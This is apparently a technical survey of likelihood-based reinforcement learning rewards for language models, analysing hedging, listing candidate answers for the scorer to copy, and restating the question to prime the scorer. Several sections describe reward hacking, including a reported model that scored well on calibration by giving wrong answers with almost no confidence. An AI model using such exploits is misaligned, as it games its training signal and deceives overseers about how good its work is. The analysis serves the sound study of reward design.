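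The disagreement depends partly on what the policy does after an uncertain calculation. Suppose the policy is learning a method that gives the right answer 60% of the time. If it presents each result as certain, its expected log-probability reward is −1.86, which is worse than hedging without the calculation, so training would discourage the method before it became reliable. If it instead gives the result a probability of 0.6 and divides the rest evenly among the other candidates, its expected reward is −1.11, which is better than hedging without the calculation. Hedging therefore replaces working out the answer mainly when the policy can't express partial confidence in its results.

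A model rewarded only for the accuracy of its stated confidence can earn a high reward without answering correctly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a test of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on a mathematics dataset. With log loss as the only reward, accuracy on the test questions was 0.0001, while the average calibration error was only 0.005. The model had probably learned to give wrong answers and report almost no confidence in them, which kept its calibration error low.

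Adding a bonus for correct answers doesn't fully solve this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that the logarithmic penalty can outweigh the bonus, giving a less accurate answer a higher expected reward. If the model reports its confidence honestly and the bonus is 1, an answer that is certain to be wrong has an expected reward of 0, while one with a 27% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31. With the Brier score, the expected reward is the square of the chance of being right, so it is always higher for a more accurate answer.

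A likelihood reward rules out this particular trick because it uses the probability of the reference answer. A policy gains nothing by being sure that another answer is wrong unless that leaves more probability for the right one.

### Accuracy and perplexity after training

Kwiatkowski and colleagues provide the main evidence from training. They trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They sampled 32 rollouts per problem and averaged the results over two training runs.

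They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, and with sampling, which draws tokens according to their probabilities. The gap between the two accuracies shows hedging in the answer probabilities. In the four-candidate example, a policy whose answer probabilities match its beliefs is right 40% of the time with greedy decoding but only 28% with sampling, because it often draws one of the less likely answers. A policy that commits to A is right 40% of the time with greedy decoding and 39% with sampling.

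Each cell below gives greedy accuracy, sampled accuracy and the perplexity of the reference answer. A lower perplexity means the policy gave the answer's tokens higher probabilities.

| Model and dataset | Log-probability reward | Mean-token-probability reward | Sequence-probability reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 43.3 / 34.7 / 2.2 | 44.0 / 38.4 / 3.0 | 44.2 / 41.4 / 7.1 | 42.7 / 41.4 / 13.9 |
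| Qwen, MATH | 56.8 / 44.2 / 1.6 | 57.4 / 47.3 / 2.0 | 56.5 / 53.3 / 5.9 | 55.9 / 55.4 / 8.3 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 32.4 / 18.0 / 2.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 / 3.7 | 31.8 / 28.5 / 10.3 | 28.6 / 28.5 / 16.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 37.9 / 25.8 / 1.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 / 2.3 | 38.7 / 36.8 / 15.3 | 38.3 / 38.6 / 34.9 |

The log-probability and binary columns follow the pattern of the example. Llama trained on MATH with log-probability rewards lost almost nine points when it sampled its answers, while the version trained with binary rewards lost about one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that log-probability training keeps some probability on every plausible answer, so the policy is not "*confidently* wrong". A probability reward is almost the same whether the right answer has a probability of 0.01 or 0.

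The spread did not lower greedy accuracy, which was similar under all four rewards. The reasoning also helped in ways other than hedging. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama to give the MATH answers without any reasoning, its greedy accuracy was 14.4% and its perplexity 2.6, both worse than with log-probability rewards. The same rewards nearly eliminated the reasoning on datasets with long answers, so these figures apply only to short answers.

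Two details don't fit the simple example. The mean-token-probability reward produced a larger gap than the sequence-probability reward in every row. The two rewards are identical for one-token answers, so the difference must come from longer ones. The accuracy check also required an exact match, so some of the probability that the policy spread out may have gone to other wordings of the right answer rather than to rival answers.

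A more serious complication is that the policy scored itself, and each update trained its answer probabilities as well as its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues raised the risk of training the reference answer after wrong reasoning. This could teach the policy to assign less probability to its own conclusions, even if their wording stayed the same. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed spread-out answer probabilities in training, but their figures can't show whether the reasoning text had become more hesitant.

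### Evidence that models commit too early

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, looked at the text itself and worry about the opposite problem, arguing that rewards centred on a single answer make models commit too early. Their task is to predict the next word of a passage. One passage says that Mary works in a hospital with patients and other medical staff, and ends with "Mary is a". The untrained model prefers "nurse" to "doctor", although both fit. If the next word in the dataset is "nurse", reasoning that presents it as the only possibility earns a high reward, so training can make the model argue confidently for a word it only mildly preferred.

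The scoring-rule analysis gives the same result for binary and probability rewards. A log-probability reward would heavily penalize the same confidence whenever a similar passage continued with "doctor".

In BOW, the policy reads the passage and describes which words could plausibly come next. A frozen scorer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then reads the description without the passage. The core reward is the probability the scorer gives to the first token of the true next word. Shen and colleagues used GRPO to train two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 45,000 places in narrative prose where predicting the next word takes some inference.

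During training, some descriptions shrank to a few candidate words or to the favourite word wrapped in longer prose. To discourage this, Shen and colleagues added a breadth regulariser, a penalty on descriptions that move the scorer too far from its own view of the passage:

reward = P(w | z) − α × Σᵥ |P(v | z) − P(v | x)|

Here x is the passage, z is the description, w is the true next token, and v runs over the tokens the scorer considers. The weight α was 0.1. The sum is zero when the scorer assigns the same probabilities given the description as it does given the passage. It can't exceed 2, so the penalty is at most 0.2.

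The table gives the results for Qwen in per cent. The first column is how often the model handled an ambiguous reference correctly, and the second is how often it gave only one meaning when asked to define a word with several. For the third, people compared the reasoning of four models on 150 passages and picked the one that best covered the plausible next words, with ties allowed.

| Training | Ambiguous references, correct | Only one meaning given | Judged most comprehensive |
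|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 48.2 | 48 |
| Binary reward | 56.4 | 48.5 | 25 |
| Log-probability lift | 15.4 | 61.1 | not tested |
| BOW, core reward | 50.7 | 44.4 | 52 |
| BOW with breadth regulariser | 78.9 | 31.9 | 83 |

In the human ratings, the model trained with binary rewards did much worse than the untrained model, which is the most direct evidence that a reward can narrow the reasoning text. But the trained model did better on ambiguous references, so the narrowing did not carry over to every task.

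The Qwen model trained with log-probability lift gave a single meaning more often than any other Qwen model, which goes against the scoring-rule prediction that a log-probability reward should favour keeping alternatives open. With Llama, the same reward left the rate unchanged at 28.2%. The result doesn't show whether the Qwen model's next-word reasoning became narrower, because defining words is a different task from predicting them and Shen and colleagues did not include this model in the human comparison.

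The core reward is a probability, which should favour commitment, but training on it did not make the reasoning narrower than the untrained model's. One reason may be that GRPO's division can favour hedging, as described above. Another may be that Shen and colleagues flattened the scorer's probabilities with a temperature of 5, which raises each one to the power of 1/5 and rescales the results. In the four-candidate example, this lowers the reward for commitment from 0.39 to 0.29, but the reward for matching the beliefs only from 0.28 to 0.26.

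Broader reasoning was a worse match for the next word people expected. When the same people chose the best match, the core version got 81% and the regularised version 41%. For "The thunderstorm was getting closer, so I rolled up the", the untrained model's reasoning included "window" and "curtains". The regularised model's reasoning included them too, but ended with the prediction that the next word would probably be a noun related to weather, outdoor activities, rolling things up or the speaker's surroundings, or else a phrase that continues the story. This is like concluding that the answer to a mathematics problem is probably a number.

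Hedging in prose has therefore appeared in training, but under a reward that deliberately encouraged it, because Shen and colleagues wanted broad descriptions. A plain log-probability reward might produce similar prose in mathematical reasoning, but this is still only a prediction from its formula.

### Spreading answers across rollouts

A policy can also cover several answers by committing to different ones in different rollouts. Suppose each rollout picks one answer at random (A 40% of the time, each of the others 20%) and gives it a probability of 0.97. The next table compares this with the earlier strategies under the ordinary log-probability reward and JEPO's group reward, which averages the probabilities from all rollouts before taking the logarithm.

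| Policy | Average log-probability reward | JEPO group reward, four rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Always commits to A | −2.78 | −2.78 |
| Commits to varying answers | −3.32 | −2.09 |
| Matches the beliefs in every rollout | −1.33 | −1.33 |

Varying the answer across rollouts is the worst strategy under the ordinary reward, because every wrong guess receives its full penalty. In JEPO, one good rollout can make up for several bad ones, so varying the answer beats always choosing A. With four rollouts, it still earns less than hedging within each rollout, because four random answers often don't include the right one. The gap shrinks as the group grows, and in a very large group both strategies earn about −1.33.

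JEPO credits each rollout with exactly the amount it adds to the expected group reward, so within a particular group it can give more credit to a commitment than to a hedge. Suppose four rollouts have committed to A, A, C and D. A fifth that commits to B, the missing answer, adds 0.43, while one that hedges by matching the beliefs adds 0.28. A third rollout committed to A would slightly lower the expected reward.

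The policy can't plan for this because it generates each rollout without access to the others. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with a format in which the model writes several candidates in one rollout and can make each new one different from the earlier ones. In JEPO, variety has to come from random sampling, and training can only make the less common answers more frequent when they earn credit.

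Other group rewards can have the opposite effect. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) analyses one that favours correct answers when other rollouts agree with them and wrong answers when other rollouts disagree. If all the rollouts disagree with each other, a single correct one gets the lowest reward, so the method needs a separate bonus for correctness. JEPO would give that rollout the most credit. For example, if one rollout in a group of four gives the reference answer a probability of 0.97 and the others each give it 0.01, the first rollout's credit is 3.22.

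Tang and colleagues note that the average log-probability equals JEPO's target when all the reasoning the policy might write gives the reference answer the same probability. The ordinary reward therefore penalizes disagreement between rollouts, and JEPO reduces that penalty. In their experiments on MATH, the group reward did noticeably better than the single-rollout version. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference with greedy decoding. They suspect that Tang and colleagues saw one because they sampled answers, which disadvantages a policy with spread-out answer probabilities.

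Kwiatkowski and colleagues also compared the answer's log-probability after single rollouts with the log of its average probability over 32 rollouts. The two are equal if every rollout gives the answer the same probability, and the gap grows as the rollouts disagree. For Llama on MATH, trained with groups of four, the gap per token was 0.11 with the ordinary log-probability reward and 0.44 with JEPO, and sampled accuracy was 31.8% and 35.9%, respectively. The gap and accuracy were both higher with JEPO for both models on both datasets, as one would expect if its rollouts hedged less individually and differed more from one another. However, the sequence-probability reward produced a gap of 1.04 without any group reward. Rollouts that each commit to an answer will often disagree anyway, so the gap alone doesn't show that JEPO taught the policy to divide the candidates among its rollouts.

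## Listing the options so that the scorer can copy one

Hedging changes how the scorer divides its probability among the candidate answers. When an answer is several tokens long, the scorer also has to predict its exact wording, and a policy can make that easier by listing, or writing out several complete candidates in its reasoning. For example, the scorer can copy a name from the list "It could be Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner, Enrico Fermi or Niels Bohr", but not from the hedge "It is hard to say which physicist it was". A policy can also list without hedging, by naming all four physicists and then firmly choosing one.

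### How a scorer copies from the reasoning

Attention heads in a transformer bring information from earlier tokens into the current prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that copy from earlier text. If token B followed token A before and A appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. The first layer stores, at B's position, that A came just before it. When A appears again, the second layer finds that position and retrieves B. Because the head copies from the text in front of the model, it also works for names and formulas that the model would not have produced by itself.

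Teacher forcing makes this copying especially useful. Suppose the reference answer is "Lise Meitner", the reasoning contains the list above, and each word is one token. The scorer has to divide the probability of the first token among "Otto", "Lise", "Enrico" and "Niels". The scoring procedure then supplies "Lise", which occurs only once in the list, so the scorer can copy the word that follows it, "Meitner".

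A case study in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) shows how much writing out an answer can raise its likelihood. It tracks the average log-probability per token of two wordings of the same date, "25 May 1965" and "May 25, 1965", while an agent searches for the date. After two searches, the values were −5.44 and −3.09. After the agent wrote its answer, they were −0.47 and 0.00, where 0.00 means near certainty. This is a single static case with one answer instead of a list, and part of the rise comes from the agent having settled on a date.

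A list helps most when an item matches the reference answer word for word, because a likelihood reward scores one exact wording. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. Disabling the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the trained policy answered "Cepheid variables" where the reference was "cepheid variable stars". A policy could therefore gain by listing several wordings of one answer, even if it would give that answer every time.

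### An example with five-token answers

The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for illustration. A question has four candidate answers, A to D, each five tokens long, and they differ at the first token. The policy's belief in A is 0.4 and its belief in each of the others is 0.2, and these beliefs are accurate. The scorer's probabilities depend on what the reasoning contains:

- If the reasoning names only A and A is the reference answer, every token gets a probability of 1.
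- If the reasoning names only A and A is wrong, the true first token gets 0.01. Each later token gets 0.3, because the scorer has to guess the wording.
- If the reasoning lists all four candidates, the true first token gets 0.25 and each later token gets 1.

Naming only A then has these expected rewards:

sequence probability: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.01 × 0.3⁴) ≈ 0.40

mean token probability: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.01 + 4 × 0.3) / 5 ≈ 0.55

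summed log-probability: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (log 0.01 + 4 × log 0.3) ≈ −5.65

Listing the options gives the whole answer a probability of 0.25, a mean token probability of (0.25 + 4) / 5 = 0.85, and a log-probability of log 0.25 ≈ −1.39. The table also includes two other ways of writing the reasoning. The first leaves the question open and names no candidate, so the first token gets 0.25 and each later token gets 0.3. The second lists all four candidates and then argues for A, so A's first token gets 0.97, the other candidates' first tokens get 0.01 each, and all later tokens get 1.

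| Reasoning | Sequence probability | Mean token probability | Summed log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only A | 0.40 | 0.55 | −5.65 |
| Leaves it open, writes no candidate | 0.002 | 0.29 | −6.20 |
| Lists all four | 0.25 | 0.85 | −1.39 |
| Lists all four, then argues for A | 0.39 | 0.88 | −2.78 |

The second and third rows have the same first-token probabilities, so copying accounts for the whole difference between them. Without the list, the hedge earns less than naming A even under the log-probability reward, which favoured hedging when answers were one token long.

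The last row matters most for the mean-token-probability reward, because it shows that the policy can gain from a list without giving up its conclusion. If A is right, the policy gets 0.99, almost as much as the 1 it would get for naming A alone. If A is wrong, it gets 0.80 instead of 0.24, because it wrote down the true answer before rejecting it. This assumes that the scorer copies as readily from a rejected candidate as from any other. The simple copying rule implies this, since it depends only on which token followed which, but a real scorer may copy less after "it can't have been Lise Meitner".

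GRPO may discourage lists even when they have the higher expected reward. Suppose A is right 60% of the time, and some rollouts in a group name only A while the rest all write the same kind of list. The expected reward is 0.70 for naming only A, 0.85 for the plain list and 0.92 for the list that argues for A. But whenever A is right, naming only A scores higher than either list, even if only by 0.006. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of the difference, so it would reinforce naming only A because A is right more often than not. In the original example, where A is right 40% of the time, it would reinforce listing.

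### The limit that averaging removes

Under the sequence-probability reward, no list can beat naming the favourite if the scorer copies perfectly. Let bₐ be the policy's belief that a is the reference answer, rₐ the probability that the scorer gives to the whole of a, and b_max the largest of the beliefs. The expected reward is the sum of bₐ × rₐ over all candidates. Since no belief is larger than b_max,

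Σₐ bₐ rₐ ≤ b_max × Σₐ rₐ ≤ b_max

The second step holds because the scorer's probabilities for different complete answers can't add up to more than 1. If the scorer copies perfectly, naming the favourite gives it a probability of 1, so the expected reward is exactly b_max. An evenly weighted list earns only the average belief of its items, which is 0.25 in the example. The result also follows from Zhou and colleagues' proof that this reward is equivalent to checking a sampled answer, because the best single guess is the most likely answer.

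The argument holds only if the score includes the marker that ends the answer. Otherwise, one candidate could be the beginning of another. After a list containing "New York" and "New York City", the scorer could give "New York" a probability of 1 and "New York City" a probability of 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

Averaging over tokens removes the limit because the probabilities only have to add up to 1 at each step. After "Lise", the scorer divides its probability among possible next tokens, and after "Otto" it does so again from the start. "Meitner" can therefore have a probability of 1 after "Lise" while "Hahn" has a probability of 1 after "Otto". The sequence probabilities of the four listed candidates in the example add up to 1, but their mean token probabilities add up to 3.4. For an evenly weighted list of k candidates with n tokens each, the expected reward is

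(1/k + n − 1) / n

which approaches 1 as the answers get longer, provided that the list contains the right one.

Yu and colleagues chose the mean for its stability, but that stability also lets a list score well without choosing an answer. They compared the mean with the n-th root of the product of the token probabilities, whereas VeriFree uses the plain product. Taking the root doesn't restore the limit. In the example, listing the options would earn about 0.76 with the root, and naming A would earn about 0.49.

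Log-probability is a proper scoring rule, so matching the beliefs still gives the best expected reward, −1.33, but the plain list comes within 0.06 of it. Hedging without a list would be unlikely to get that close, because the scorer would still have to predict the wording of every candidate. *GeneralThinker* uses the summed log-probability, so the incentive to list the options applies to it.

### Longer lists, longer answers and missing answers

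Adding options to the list barely lowers the mean-token-probability reward. With five-token answers, an evenly weighted list gets 0.90 with two options, 0.85 with four, 0.82 with ten and 0.80 with a hundred. The log-probability rewards for the same lists are −0.69, −1.39, −2.30 and −4.61. If the favourite's chance of being right stays at 0.4, a list of up to about 285 options that contains the right answer gets a higher log-probability reward than naming the favourite.

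The next table keeps four options and changes the length of the answers.

| Tokens per answer | Mean token probability: names A | Mean token probability: lists all | Log-probability: names A | Log-probability: lists all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.63 | −3.49 | −1.39 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.85 | −5.65 | −1.39 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.96 | −16.49 | −1.39 |

Under sequence probability, naming A earns a reward of about 0.40 and listing the options earns 0.25, regardless of answer length. When answers are one token long, the scorer has nothing left to copy after the first token, so listing the options only hedges between them.

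The gain also depends on how well the scorer can predict the later tokens without the list. "York City" is easy to predict after "New", whether or not the reasoning contains the full name. In the five-token example, the list loses its advantage under the mean-token-probability reward once the scorer gives the later tokens a probability of about 0.94 without it. Listing should therefore help most with unfamiliar strings, such as long formulas and rare names.

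A list can also leave out the right answer. Suppose the true tokens then get the same probabilities as after a wrong commitment. With the favourite's chance still at 0.4, listing four candidates beats naming the favourite as long as the list misses the right answer less than about 50% of the time under mean token probability, or 53% under log-probability. This makes it worthwhile to add unlikely candidates. If four listed candidates include the right answer 90% of the time, adding a fifth raises the expected reward when its chance of being right is above 1.5% for mean token probability, 2.6% for log-probability, or 22.5% for sequence probability.

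These calculations assume perfect copying, which is harder when the candidates resemble each other. If the candidates are "x = 3, y = 5", "x = 3, y = 7", "x = 4, y = 5" and "x = 4, y = 7", there are two possible values for x and two for y, so even a perfect copier gives two of the tokens a probability of 0.5. The product of the token probabilities is still 0.25, but if the answer has five tokens, their mean falls from 0.85 to 0.80.

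The repeated tokens also give the scorer several places to copy from. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studied heads that copy from far back in a text, using novels as test material. The heads chose the earlier occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it only about half the time. Next-token predictions based on the heads' choices were right 47% of the time in one setting and 62% in a stricter setting that made fewer predictions. Copying from a short list just before the answer is easier than copying from a novel, but the scorer could still copy from the wrong item.

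Copying can also fail over long distances. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested models on random sequences in which the second half repeats the first. At a length of 2,048 tokens, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters had an average loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token equal probability. Meaningful answers are easier to copy than random tokens, so a scorer may still be able to copy from a list. But a very long list, or one placed early in long reasoning, could help less than the formulas predict.

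### When the prompt already contains the options

A multiple-choice question puts the candidate answers in the scorer's input before the policy writes anything. If the reference answer is the full text of an option, the scorer can copy that text from the prompt, whatever the reasoning contains. A reference answer that is only a letter leaves nothing to copy after the first token.

With the same five-token numbers, naming only A would earn an average mean-token-probability reward of 0.88, because the later tokens get a probability of 1 even when A is wrong. Repeating all four options would earn 0.85, so the reward doesn't favor doing so. The printed options also make the reward less sensitive to the choice of answer, because a wrong choice earns 0.80 instead of 0.24, while a right one still earns 1.

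RLPR's baseline corrects for options listed in the prompt, because the baseline score, computed without any reasoning, benefits from them too. If the baseline score is 0.85, a right choice gets a lift of 0.15, and a wrong one gets zero after clipping.

On an open question, the scorer has no options to copy when the baseline is computed. Suppose the baseline is 0.29, the value for an undecided scorer with no candidates written out. The list then gets a lift of 0.56. Naming A gets a lift of 0.71 when A is right and zero otherwise, which averages 0.28. The baseline therefore removes the benefit of options supplied by the prompt, but not of options written by the policy.

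### What trained policies wrote

The closest documented case of listing in training is in the next-word experiments of Shen and colleagues, where some descriptions shrank to a few candidate words. But the task was to describe plausible next words, which is close to listing them. The reward also used only the first token of the true word, so the policy could not gain by making later tokens copyable.

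For longer reasoning, the incentive to list options is still only a prediction from the reward formulas. Zhou and colleagues print three responses from policies trained with VeriFree. Two of them answer open training questions, and neither lists rival answers. One gives "Class 6" in its first sentence as the hazard class for a skull-and-crossbones label, and the other names Cepheid variables straight away.

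The third response does go through a list. The test question, on moral development, offers ten options, and the trained policy comments on each before choosing E, the correct answer. The untrained model discusses the topic in a paragraph and chooses F. This is weak evidence for the exploit because the options were already in the prompt, the reference answer was a single letter, and the policy gave reasons for rejecting the other options. VeriFree also uses the sequence-probability reward, under which a list has no advantage over giving only the favoured answer. Going through the options may have been better reasoning, and one selected example can't show how often training produced this behaviour.

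Yu et al. and Kwiatkowski et al. mainly report accuracy, reward and length, which can't show whether the mean-token-probability reward teaches a policy to list options. Yu et al. found that responses grew steadily longer during RLPR training and took this as a sign of deeper reasoning, but added lists would also lengthen responses. Accuracy doesn't separate the two explanations either, because a policy that lists several candidates and then argues for one gives the same final answer as a policy that names only that one.

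One result counts against listing. The formulas predict the largest gains for long answers, but when Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained policies with the mean-token-probability reward on long proofs and open-ended instructions, the policies' reasoning ended up at about 9 to 15 tokens, including formatting. That is too short to hold a list of full answers. The example suggests this happened because a policy is very unlikely to write a whole proof in the reference's exact wording, so almost every list would leave out the reference answer.

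A different likelihood reward did teach a policy to write predictable text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes training with a bonus based on the probability of the policy's own response, given only if the response also passed a check. Average response length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Repeated text is easy to predict because a model can copy it from earlier text. That policy wrote both the original text and the repetition. A policy that lists options, however, gains from copying only if one option closely matches an answer it has never been shown.

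## Restating the question and priming the scorer

A policy has to guess the answer to include it in a list, but it can always repeat the question in its reasoning. The repetition is never wrong, and it can make the reference answer more probable. This is a form of priming, which raises the answer's likelihood through format, vocabulary or nearby context without adding information about the answer. A restatement is content-free in the same sense as a universal prefix, because an ideal reader who knows the question learns nothing from a second copy, but its text changes with each question.

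### How a second copy helps

**Relevant words next to the answer.** Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave five language models short queries such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". Before the query they put a related fact about bananas, an unrelated fact about Canada's capital, or a single random word such as "Promotion". In every case the word from the added text became more probable as the next word. Such words typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the added text could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. It differs from the copying that helps with lists, because the word only has to have appeared somewhere, without a matching token before it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the effect as a gain in log-probability:

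Δ = log P(w | c, q) − log P(w | q)

Here q is the query, c is the added text and w is a token in c. The hypothesis is that Δ is positive on average for every such token. A factor of 10 to 100 corresponds to a Δ between 2.3 and 4.6.

In most likelihood rewards, the scorer's context already contains the question, so restating it adds a second occurrence of each word, closer to the answer. Niu and colleagues measured the effect of a word's first occurrence, which may be much larger than the effect of its second.

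Raising the probability of such improbable tokens increases a log-probability reward the most, but with Ranard's floor, a rise from 0.001 to 0.1 would not increase the reward.

If a question asks for a fraction in lowest terms, repeating that instruction just before the answer can make decimals less probable. Niu and colleagues show a similar effect with the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations included "love" and "football", but they shifted to words such as "Spanish" when the prompt followed a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia. That sentence didn't mention Argentina, but it showed what kind of answer to expect. Unrelated facts and random words slightly lowered the correct answer's score in four of the five models, so added text has to match the question to help, as a restatement always does. Even a vague hint can be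 enough. In one of Ranard's toy equations, a sentence with the phrase "some equations involving some sums" raised the floored score by 0.44 per token.

Long answers often repeat the wording of the question. *NOVER* (2025), which trains policies with a reward based on the perplexity of the reference answer, gives an example about how the body eliminates excess cholesterol. In it, 22 of the reference answer's 50 words belong to phrases taken from the question, including "dietary factors such as fiber intake" and "the gastrohepatic cycle". If the policy's output restates the question, the scorer can copy these phrases from the restatement under teacher forcing, whether or not the reasoning is right.

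*NOVER* compares two responses to this question and presents the one with the lower perplexity, 1.41 against 1.52, as clearly better. Both begin by repeating the question's opening phrase. The preferred response then names the gastrohepatic cycle as the mechanism, as the reference does, while the other names the excretion of bile acids. The preferred response is right about fibre, which the other gets backwards. But it wrongly says that the small intestine turns cholesterol into bile acids, while the other correctly names the liver. The lower perplexity could therefore come from better content or from wording closer to the reference.

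### When restating is useful reasoning

Restating the question can also help a model solve it. A transformer reads from left to right, so it processes the first words of a question without the later ones. A second copy lets it process the first words again with the whole question available. A restatement can also turn a story into quantities or correct a misreading. *EchoPrompt* (2023) turned this into a prompting method by adding the instruction "Let's repeat the question." before the model answers.

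Reasoning models often restate the question without being told to. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, found restatements at the start of 71% to 86% of responses from three open models to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was correct in 63.8% of responses with a restatement and 57.2% of those without, although the questions in the two groups may differ in difficulty. Inserting a restatement into failed responses gives better evidence that restating helps. It raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points in two reasoning models and made no difference in a base model without reasoning training. The models wrote these answers themselves, so the gain can't come only from making a reference answer's wording more familiar.

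Hao and colleagues also measured how much a restatement raised the log-likelihood of the rest of the response. The gain per token was 1.14 in 819 correct responses and 1.29 in 500 wrong ones, so each token became about 3.1 and 3.6 times as probable on average. They suggest that a restatement may act like confirmation bias, making flawed reasoning look more plausible. However, the model wrote the rest of each response after the restatement, so that text should be less likely without it. They also scored the model's own reasoning, while a likelihood reward scores a reference answer that isn't in the policy's context.

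A restatement works as reasoning if it makes the right answer more probable relative to wrong answers of the same form. If it raises the probabilities of all these answers together, it is priming. A likelihood reward increases in both cases because it uses only the probability of the reference answer.

Hao and colleagues did not train these models on a likelihood reward, so the idea that such a reward would encourage empty restatements is a prediction. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B already restated the question in about 75% of its responses, though. If that rate were the same for every question, about 90% of groups of eight rollouts would include some with a restatement and some without, which would give GRPO a difference to reinforce.

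### Forecasts against nearby text

Ranard's benchmark gives the most detailed measurements of how context alone affects a likelihood score. It is a static test and involved no reinforcement learning. It uses 1363 equation endings from 138 recent papers in quantum physics, high-energy theory and mathematical physics. A script cuts each equation at an operator or relation sign in its middle third and hides the remaining 50 to 400 characters. The model under test, called the predictor, reads the preceding 10,000 characters and the visible start of the equation, then writes a forecast of the ending.

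The frozen scorer doesn't receive those 10,000 characters. Its prompt contains the start of the equation completed with the forecast, a line announcing the same equation, and the start of the equation again. Ranard then computes the score of the true ending from its token probabilities pₜ:

score = (1/n) × Σₜ max(log pₜ, −2)

He introduced the floor because a good forecast can greatly increase the penalty for a small mismatch. After several tokens that match the forecast, the scorer assigns a high probability to the forecast's next token, so a harmless difference in notation lowers the score more than it would without a forecast. With the Qwen3-8B scorer and no floor, forecasts from GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest predictor, made the true endings less likely than nearby source text did, by 0.05 to 0.09 per token, but adding the floor reversed the result, making the endings more likely by 0.08 to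 0.11.

The source text controls test whether a predictor could earn the same score by filling its forecast with context. In the same-budget control, the scorer reads the text just before the equation instead of a forecast, and this text can be at most 40 characters longer than the hidden ending. Another control allows three times as much text. For the strongest control, Ranard fine-tuned the Qwen scorer to predict endings from context alone, using a training objective based on the floored score, and tested it on papers left out of the fine-tuning.

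The table gives results for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort with the Qwen scorer. The lift is the gain per token over an empty forecast slot, and the last column compares the forecast with each control on the same equations.

| Condition | Equations | Lift | Forecast's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby text, same budget | 731 | 0.096 | 0.202 |
| Nearby text, triple budget | 731 | 0.164 | 0.134 |
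| Scorer fine-tuned on context alone | 220 | 0.200 | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 forecast | 731 | 0.298 | |

The forecasts beat the fine-tuned scorer by 0.082, more than six times the standard error of 0.013. Forecasts from GPT-5.4 nano did not beat it. Ranard doesn't say by how much the two differed, but his other figures allow a rough estimate. At its best setting, GPT-5.4 nano beat the same-budget text by 0.108, and that text beat the empty slot by 0.096. Together these give a gain of about 0.20 over the empty slot, the same as the fine-tuned scorer's, although the three figures come from different sets of equations.

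On all 1363 equations, every predictor beat the same-budget text under both scorers. With Qwen as the scorer, the best advantages were 0.201 for GPT-5.5, 0.184 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.108 for GPT-5.4 nano. With Kimi K2.6, they were 0.170, 0.153 and 0.076. GPT-5.5 reached 0.166 under Qwen with its reasoning switched off, so using an average of about 4,800 hidden reasoning tokens added only 0.035. Ranard acknowledges that the score reflects both reasoning and knowledge of how technical papers are written.

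Nearby text produced between a third and just over half of the forecast's lift, though it predicts nothing. In one printed example it beat a forecast from GPT-5.5, raising the score from −0.566 to −0.245, while the forecast raised it to −0.279. This is probably because the preceding equation in that paper contains several of the expressions in the hidden ending. Some of the lift from nearby text came from new information rather than priming, because the scorer had not read the text before and it contained information about notation and earlier formulas. In VeriFree or RLPR the scorer already has the question, so repeating it should help less.

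The effect of added text also depends on where it is placed. In a pilot, Ranard put the same source text inside the forecast slot, and it did no better than leaving the slot empty. The slot is in the middle of an equation that the scorer then predicts will be repeated, so ordinary paper text is out of place there. A prompt layout can therefore block one kind of context-stuffing. This result is weak evidence about rewards such as VeriFree and RLPR, where the reasoning slot is meant for prose and a restated question fits naturally.

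Forecasts had a much smaller advantage over extra source text on longer passages. Ranard tested 661 continuations of mixed prose and equations from 40 papers, giving the scorer either a forecast of up to 1,000 characters or 1,000 more characters of source text. GPT-5.5's forecasts beat the extra text by 0.033 to 0.036 per token over the first 50 tokens of the true continuation, but by only 0.009 to 0.013 per token over the first 400. For long targets, extra context was nearly as useful as a strong model's forecast. That fits the idea that long answers reuse nearby phrases, but forecasts also become less accurate further ahead, which could explain the same result.

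### Can fine-tuning stand in for a priming string?

Ranard argues that fine-tuning the scorer achieves most of what priming could. Adjusting many parameters by gradient descent is generally more flexible than adding a short string to the scorer's input. The fine-tuned scorer should therefore already have the benefits of a reminder about the format, a cue to write LaTeX or a rearranged piece of nearby text. A forecast that still beats it must contribute something beyond priming.

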